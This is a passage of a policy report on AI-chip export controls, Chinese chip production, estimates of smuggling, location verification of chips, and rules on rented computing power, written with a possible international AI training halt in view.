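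SMIC does not seem to be limiting Huawei's chip production at present. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026. About 140 of the Ascend 950's dies fit on a wafer, and if 40% work, each wafer yields 56 usable dies. Huawei needs 3 million dies for 1.5 million chips, or roughly 54,000 wafers, which is less than a month's production. SMIC has other customers for those lines and the forecast may be too high, but even a third of that capacity would produce the dies in under three months.

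Memory will probably stop being Huawei's main bottleneck by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese companies can make for Huawei, but expects this to fall to 11 times by 2028 as CXMT expands. Meanwhile, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 3-fold to 9-fold. Huawei's main problem would then be that SMIC cannot print denser chips, which only better lithography or successful stacking would fix.

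### China's own lithography machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Jacobs summarises the details in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The team finished the machine in early 2025, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The team includes former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that these engineers worked under false names. The mirrors are still a weak point, because the Changchun institute developing them cannot yet match Zeiss's accuracy.

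The official target is to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Epoch AI expects advanced Chinese lithography machines only after 2030. Even after a first working chip, mass production would be a long way off, because it requires a machine that prints thousands of wafers with very few faults.

Later news has been about light sources. In 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a source with an output of just over 15 watts at a trade fair in Shanghai, but did not switch it on. ASML's demonstration machines had about 10 watts in 2007, and Tom's Hardware says that even the 125 to 150 watts of a much later model were far too little for high-volume production. Langdao also seems to measure its light at the plasma, whereas ASML measures what is left after a mirror has collected and focused it, so Langdao's figure would be lower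 if measured ASML's way. Langdao expects to take another three to five years to commercialise its technology. In November 2026 EUVIC Optics raised about $7 million for a source that uses solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide ones. Its founder says the prototype is already good enough for inspecting chips and developing photoresist.

ASML needed more than a decade to get from light sources of this strength to machines that chipmakers could use for mass production. China may be faster, because it knows which approach works and has hired people who helped make it work. But these start-ups are small, and a light source is only one part of the machine.

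Chinese DUV machines are closer to being useful. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, so replacing them at 20 a year would take Aishengna at least 17 years. Its first machines matter mainly as insurance in case Western governments stop sales or repairs.

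### Do the controls build up China's industry?

Jensen Huang has long argued that American controls help the companies they are supposed to hold back. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. He has since said that "in China, we have now dropped to zero". This is a slight exaggeration, since Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026. But Huawei has taken much of the market and expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year.

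The argument is plausible. Huawei can fund research with what it earns in its protected home market, and Chinese developers find faults in its software, which is how Nvidia's software became so good. Epoch AI describes the same process but considers it to be at an early stage, and says Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025), a newspaper column, makes a similar argument about lithography, saying that the blockade spurred the EUV project.

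Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and MIT Technology Review's *China has never had a real chip industry* describes a state-backed company's plan to spend $24 billion on a memory factory in Wuhan. Beijing's later refusal of the H20 and H200 also supports this reply, because it means Beijing itself caused part of Nvidia's loss of market share. Huang could answer that Beijing refused the chips because it had learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers. The refusal alone cannot show which explanation is right.

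The dates do not settle the question either. Jacobs describes the EUV prototype as part of a six-year programme, which would have begun around 2019, before the main controls but around the time American pressure stopped ASML from selling China an EUV machine. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of Chinese spending on chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Huang's theory predicts such a rise, but a subsidy programme that was starting to work could also have produced it.

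Comparing different tools would give better evidence of whether controls cause the growth. If they do, Chinese suppliers should have gained most in the tools that foreigners may not sell to China, and much less in equally difficult tools that China can freely import. Chip-stacking equipment is a possible test, because most of it is not restricted. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such equipment, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Chinese companies evidently buy foreign tools when they are allowed to, which supports Huang. But the Chinese company Naura introduced a competing machine in March 2026 without any ban to protect it. Deciding between the theories would require market shares for many kinds of tool, and some allowance for Washington's choice to restrict the tools China most wanted.

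Even if Huang is right about the cause, selling chips might not help with a halt. The nearly 880,000 H200s that Washington had licensed by May 2026 equal Huawei's output for the year in H100-equivalents. To offset that added supply, the sales would have to reduce Huawei's later production by the same amount, which is most of what Epoch AI expects it to make in 2028 with Chinese memory. That seems unlikely while Huawei is short of memory rather than customers. The argument for selling is stronger over ten or twenty years, because a complete Chinese supply chain would make any later attempt to withhold chips useless.

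### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also name SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other Chinese chipmakers in the law, so officials would normally have to refuse licences to sell them equipment, spare parts or technical support.

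The MATCH Act targets the Netherlands and Japan as much as China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. The bill would give the Dutch and Japanese governments a limited time to adopt matching rules, after which Washington would extend its foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines. The limit is 240 days in the House text and 150 in the Senate text, with a possible 90 more, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill by amuse on X.

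A ban on sales alone would come rather late, because Chinese factories already have more than twice as many DUV machines as at the end of 2023. Chinese buyers' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), CXMT and the memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

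Servicing offers more leverage because these machines need constant adjustment and new parts. The same report says yields would begin to suffer within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. However, Congress has weakened the servicing provision. Eastland reports that the earlier text would have banned companies from servicing restricted tools, but the version for the defence bill would require them to get American permission first. The effect would therefore depend on how often the administration granted it.

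Cutting off service might also help Chinese toolmakers. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that Aishengna would probably take over the machines, hire ASML's local staff and learn from both. Chinese engineers can already take a machine apart, but they have less reason to risk breaking one while ASML keeps it running.

The Dutch government has called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable" and prefers to judge exports case by case. The bill could hurt the Dutch company ASML, which got nearly a third of its revenue from China in 2025 and 19% in the first nine months of 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that ASML earns from servicing machines in China. China could also restrict exports of raw materials to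 Europe. It now threatens heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML might have to break either American or Chinese rules.

Japanese companies have similar interests. Tokyo Electron earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, and Nikon makes one of the DUV machines the bill would cover. If the Netherlands blocked sales of these machines to China and Japan did not, Nikon could take some of ASML's customers, so each government has a reason to wait for the other. The toolmakers also use their Chinese revenue to fund the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors.

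If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, allies took the full 240 days and Washington then refused all servicing, yields would start to fall between August 2028 and February 2029. The loss would hurt CXMT first, because memory limits how many AI chips China can make. SMIC appears to have enough spare capacity that its yield could fall by half without reducing the number of Ascend chips. But by then Huawei would have received two more years of Chinese HBM, and the ban would not affect chips Huawei had already sold.

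## Whether chips can be kept from smugglers and tracked

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI compute, about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time, and about three-quarters of what Huawei will produce in China in 2026. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

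### Estimating a hidden trade

Epoch AI combined two methods to make the estimate. It first looked at how chips leave the legal market. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raised the figure to account for undetected smuggling.

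The second adjustment causes most of the uncertainty. Suppose investigators have correctly identified 200,000 smuggled chips. If they catch 80% of the trade, the total is 250,000, but if they catch 10%, it is 2 million. Epoch AI thinks about 25% is most likely, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 smuggled chips.

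The other method multiplies the likely number of sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal, by the likely sales of each. In 2024 two American newspapers each found between 70 and 100 distributors. For that year Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ones give 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how little anyone knows about this market. After an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, the median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

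The lower limit of 290,000 is less certain than it appears. Epoch AI calculated it by averaging random draws from the two methods, which have separate lower limits of 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging narrows the range, which is reasonable only if the errors in the two methods are largely unrelated.

Other evidence also suggests a large smuggling trade. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Customs records are harder for a seller to exaggerate. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. Trade figures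 can disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and involves goods that smugglers want.

Smuggling also seems to have grown between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate rises from 169,000 smuggled chips to 280,000. Their total computing power triples, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Part of the increase came from the American ban on the H20 in April 2025, which gave buyers more reason to use the black market. Several large smuggling operations have since been broken up, so the trade may have shrunk.

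### What smuggled chips could train

Even the low estimate would be enough for a very large training run if one project had all the chips:

290,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP per second

5 × 10^26 ÷ (1.16 × 10^20) = 4.3 × 10^6 seconds, or about 50 days

But the chips are probably scattered. Many of the sellers reporters interviewed had only dozens of chips, and one said companies usually ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Some buyers want even fewer. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The smuggled chips also span several generations, which makes them harder to use together in one run, and their owners bought them for their own purposes. Collecting 290,000 of them and running them together would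 take a government order, a fast network and about 370 megawatts of power, not counting cooling.

A few smuggling channels may be much larger than the rest. Two alleged schemes account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, and a single customer could have bought a large part of what either one supplied.

A dangerous project might need only a small share of the smuggled chips. If the required compute is 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling for each project is about 7,900 H100s, which is less than 3% of the low estimate of smuggled chips. At 10^28 FLOP, the ceiling is about 790,000, which is more than the median estimate but only half of the high one. Smuggling at the present scale would therefore defeat a halt at 10^26 FLOP quite easily. At 10^28, it would be dangerous mainly as an addition to the chips that a project could buy legally or get from Huawei.

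### The American cases

The prosecuted schemes follow a fairly regular pattern. An American company or its foreign distributor sells servers to a buyer in a country where the sale is legal, often in Southeast Asia. The buyer is either a shell company or a real one that orders far more than it can use. Brokers then send the servers on to China with false paperwork. CNAS describes smugglers relabelling shipments as tea or toys. The profits are good. In one case on Epoch AI's list, chips that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million.

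In the largest case, prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion in servers to a pass-through company that was sending them to China. The prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China through brokers, so the true figure may be much higher. They have yet to prove these claims in court.

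In November, the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. Charges are not proof, and most of the allegations that Epoch AI uses have not been proven in court either. The case of a company called Hao Global has gone further, with a plea deal that covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. Those chips account for less than 1% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list.

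Charging smugglers may deter others, and each case can reveal earlier shipments. But finding out about shipments after they have arrived does not recover the chips, so blocking them does much more to halt rival projects than discovering shipments later.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose former head had ties to Nvidia's chief executive, shows how slow tracking chips can be. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia had counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Most of the missing 50,000 would be Blackwells, so Epoch AI estimates that they equal 111,000 H100s in computing power. Together, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 26 days.

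A gap in an inventory does not prove smuggling. The chips might have been in storage or at sites Nvidia had not counted, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, agents from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* points out that the Justice Department still announced no charges against Megaspeed or the executive in its statement of November 2026, 17 months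 after the inspection.

The "no sell" list may not have stopped the supply either. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department had allowed it to ship to Megaspeed.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged it, after long denying it. He testified that Nvidia had learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. But The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling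 in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating.

Huang said the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia has an interest in saying that it cannot follow its chips that far, but the cases suggest that sellers lose track of chips after one or two resales. He gave no figure for the trade in his testimony. In October, Nvidia had called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of a third.

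### Inspection, declaration and timed signals

Officials can check where a chip is by sending an inspector, by asking the owner, or by exchanging signals with the chip itself. An inspector can read serial numbers and see whether the machines are running, but inspections are expensive, and an owner might move borrowed chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspector. A live video tour costs less, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that it is easier to fake. A declaration, in which the owner certifies that every chip is where it should be, is cheaper still. It helps against carelessness and lets prosecutors charge an owner who lied with making a false statement, but it probably won't deter a smuggler who has already set up a shell company.

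Timed signals rely on physics instead of the owner's honesty. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

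greatest distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum, so a reply within 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds) puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away:

300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. The larger limit, based on the speed in a vacuum, is the safe one to use if someone might have built a radio or satellite link.

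Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. The nearest part of China, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds by radio or 20 by fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China. The owner can fake a longer distance by delaying the chip's reply, but not a shorter one.

A slow reply is less informative because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to calculate its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the distance calculated for fibre, so an honest data centre with a poor connection might fail the test. Officials would then need to use a closer server or send an inspector. The method also works badly near borders. A chip in northern Vietnam could be a short drive from China, and only a very fast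 reply to a very near server could show which side of the border it was on.

In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system using timed signals would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Developers have since demonstrated the idea on H100s, which can already prove their identity cryptographically. But a chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected, so timed signals reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, as IAPS notes. The American cases suggest that this is when many of them disappear. IAPS suggests using signals as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

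### Protecting the chip's key

The timing test shows only that something holding the chip's secret key is nearby. If a smuggler copied the key into a cheap computer in Malaysia, that computer would answer every signal on time while the chip worked in China. Forwarding the signals from Malaysia to the chip in China would not work, because the extra distance would delay the reply. The smuggler has to get the key out of the chip, so keeping the key secret is the most important part of the design.

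Chip designers can make it difficult to extract a chip's key by keeping it in a protected circuit that uses the key but never outputs it, but they cannot guarantee that extraction is impossible. A state laboratory can open a chip, examine it under a microscope and measure its power use for as long as it likes, and researchers have broken comparable protections before. A more realistic standard is tamper evidence, which means that extracting the key leaves damage an inspector can recognise. Because this standard still requires inspections, it would work reasonably well at a declared data centre, where inspectors could examine a random sample of chips, but it would not help with chips that have already disappeared.

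Giving every chip its own key would limit the harm from a successful attack. A smuggler who needed 10,000 chips would have to open each one, and would ruin some in the process. A software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would be much worse.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Its terms have changed several times. The House Rules Committee's July draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certification by an American-based company that controlled the chips, or timed signals through a landmark server. An August version from the same committee (2025) would have required location verification within a year of enactment, before a chip was exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

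The June 2026 version from the House Rules Committee (2026) is more cautious. The Commerce Department would first assess which mechanisms could reliably detect diversion, what they would cost, and whether they were technically feasible. A requirement to verify diversion would follow within a year of enactment. The final text may differ.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provided the money. That is about the price of 400 H100s. The low figure suggests that companies, not the government, would do most of the work, and it would pay for few foreign inspections.

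Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, recalled to MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not answer requests to confirm it.

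Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account needs some support, and one of Nvidia's own products provides a little. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could determine which country a chip was in. Tracking a willing customer's chips therefore seems feasible. The industry's objection is stronger if tracking has to work against an owner who is trying to defeat it.

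The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* similarly objects that location methods can be brittle and have not been tested at scale. It adds that owners can easily fake a location that the device reports itself. This is true, but the argument is weaker against timed signals, where faking a location requires a stolen key. The article also warns that new functions in a chip would give hackers new ways in, and compares them with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that was designed to give the government access and that almost nobody adopted.

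The bill's supporters have tried to meet this concern. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page from a campaign group that backs the bill, quotes a clause saying that the law must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (a mechanism that stops a chip outside a permitted area). That may make the chips safer for honest buyers and easier to sell, but the government could learn that a chip was in China and still be unable to turn it off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a Spanish-language report, says Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This would be much more useful for a halt than tracking, because a stolen chip would lose its value, but it would be the kind of remote control that the present bill avoids.

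On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also plans to inspect some sites after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far, and Nvidia has not said what will happen to a customer who refuses. Megaspeed is the type of company the rule covers. But a smuggler can use another type of company as a front, and Nvidia would be enforcing the rule against its own customers.

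### Which controls fail first

An international halt would need more than the tracking of new exports. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares the measures in eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. It examines which measures would stop working as the compute needed for a violation fell and smaller clusters became dangerous.

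They concluded that efforts to find hidden data centres would fail before the other controls, because inspectors have to find a building before any other measure can work there. Controls on chips in known buildings hold up better because inspectors monitor each chip and can cut off the building's electricity as a last resort. It is still hard to check what the chips are computing, but inspectors can switch them off without knowing. Tracking new chips from the factory also holds up fairly well, because so few factories make them that governments could stop production altogether if the tracking failed.

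The table shows what they say an observer could see at each size if nobody tried to hide the site, and adds how much training the chips could do in a year at 40% of their top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 1.3 × 10^25 |
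| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers too large for the building | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large industrial site, difficult to conceal | 1.3 × 10^27 |

Satellites are the best way to search for data centres because they can be used without the other country's permission. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish the detection limit precisely, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better than a public research project.

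Aircraft take sharper pictures, but only of the same roofs, and they need access to the airspace. Electricity records can reveal a steady load that does not fit a building's supposed use. But a building drawing 10 megawatts could also be a cryptocurrency mine or a factory, and one drawing 0.1 megawatts would be hard to pick out from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Getting these records also requires the power company's help, and a hidden project could generate its own electricity. Vibration sensors might confirm that there are machines underground, but someone has to put them near the site first, so they are no use for a general search.

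Sales records and informants can help find hidden chips whether or not a site has cooling towers, though a small site employs fewer people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million out of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. They expect most of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The real limit must be much lower, because a million H100s in one place would draw more than a gigawatt.

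If a project actively hides its site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Training on 100,000 for a year would use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The search methods therefore look adequate for a halt at 10^28 FLOP but not at 10^26, even if tracking of new chips works perfectly. Developers could also spread a run over several smaller sites, though this would slow training somewhat.

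They were confident that new chips could be tracked, but they assessed only whether it was technically possible, leaving out legal, commercial and political obstacles. Governments could already track every chip that leaves TSMC's factories, yet hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents appear to have reached China. So far, the rules have restricted who can buy a chip but done much less to track it after the sale.

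### Chips already sold

None of these methods recovers a chip that has already gone missing. A location requirement for new exports would not cover the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Some of these older chips could respond to timed signals after a software update, which a law-abiding owner might install, but a smuggler would keep the chips offline and could still train a model on them. A registry could show that a chip had stopped responding, but not whether it was in a secret data centre, a warehouse or a scrapyard.

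If Washington only withholds chips, it cannot seize those already in China, because American inspectors cannot search buildings there without Beijing's consent. It can only stop more from arriving and wait for the old ones to wear out. A joint halt would give the Chinese government a reason to look for the chips itself. Reselling them is legal in China and distributors advertise openly, so Beijing could demand sales records and trace many of the buyers if it wanted to find the chips.

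## Whether rented computing power can be cut off

A Chinese developer can rent the chips it wants in another country instead of smuggling them in. It can send its data and code over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there, and download the result, so the chips never enter China. Rented chips add to the computing power the developer can use just as bought or smuggled chips do, but access to them is much easier to cut off.

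### What a cloud company knows and can do

A company that sells a chip usually loses control of it. A cloud company keeps the chip and can end a customer's access within minutes by closing the account. It also has to know who is paying, how many chips they are using and for how long, because otherwise it could not send a bill. These facts are enough to calculate the most training a customer could have done. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days (2.6 × 10^6 seconds) and gets 40% of their top speed:

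10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 = about 10^25 FLOP

The cloud company can calculate this figure without looking at the customer's data. The figure doesn't show whether the customer was training a model or running an existing one, but if it is below the compute needed to train a dangerous system, the customer cannot have trained one on those chips alone.

Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so one whose account is closed can continue on other chips if it has downloaded a recent copy. A customer can also split its orders among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. The threat of a cut-off gives rivals a reason to buy their own chips, so a sudden cut-off would work best against a rival that still depends on renting.

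### Why export law missed renting

Export law regulates goods, software and technology sent to a foreign country or person. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these, so the US Commerce Department used to advise that "the service of providing computational capacity" was outside its export rules (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, cloud computing power had not counted as an export for nearly twenty years.

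In October 2023 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. This clearly covered purchases by a Chinese company's subsidiary in Thailand. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the rule did not specify whether chips were "for" a Chinese company if a Thai company bought them and rented them to the Chinese one.

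Many data centres were built to take advantage of this. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, while demand in China collapsed. The article suggests that some of the chips went on to China, but notes that there was little need for smuggling when renting appeared to be legal.

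Several reports describe Chinese companies renting restricted chips. The speech-recognition company iFlytek used Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Much newer B300 chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. These reports do not show how much computing power Chinese companies rent in total, and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips does not include rented computing power.

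The most prominent accusation concerns Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, from the restricted Blackwell generation. He also claimed that it had used GB300 servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the week before and said the model could compete with the best American ones.

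This claim is unproven, and Kratsios himself said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips for training. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day and that the Chinese government has rejected similar accusations before. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with this one.

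Even if Kratsios is right that Moonshot both bought and rented servers, only buying them without a licence would clearly have broken the export rules. The law on renting them in Thailand was unclear at the time. The Thai data centre could have ended Moonshot's access at once if Washington had persuaded it to, but somebody would have to find and seize the servers that Moonshot owned.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

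The Commerce Department released a rule on rented computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, on 19 November, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Its main change is to add section 744.24 to the export regulations.

Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from a restricted country. A company is from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 restricted countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau decides each application individually, so officials can refuse large rentals, but the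 rule does not ban them.

The requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company. At 15,800 TPP each, they total 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the customer asks for another 300, the total rises to 12.6 million, and the data centre must get a licence before it provides them. Data centres that already exceeded the limit when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period.

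Suppliers must get records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether people or companies from a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rule by not asking. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that is training models for a Chinese company.

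Dividing chips among several buildings is not enough to keep a data centre under the limit, because the bureau counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole.

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports each month what it sold and to whom. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates among the newly restricted destinations, but the rule's summary lists only the other five countries.

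Recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users, are also exempt. Chinese companies can rent any amount of computing power for them, as long as they use it for nothing else and the bureau receives a report. The exemption makes commercial sense, but it relies on somebody knowing what the chips are being used for. A data centre that rents out 10,000 H100s for recommendations would need workload verification to be sure the customer was not training a language model on them.

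### How much training the limit allows

Dividing the limit by the TPP of an H100 gives the number of chips that Chinese customers can rent from a data centre without a licence:

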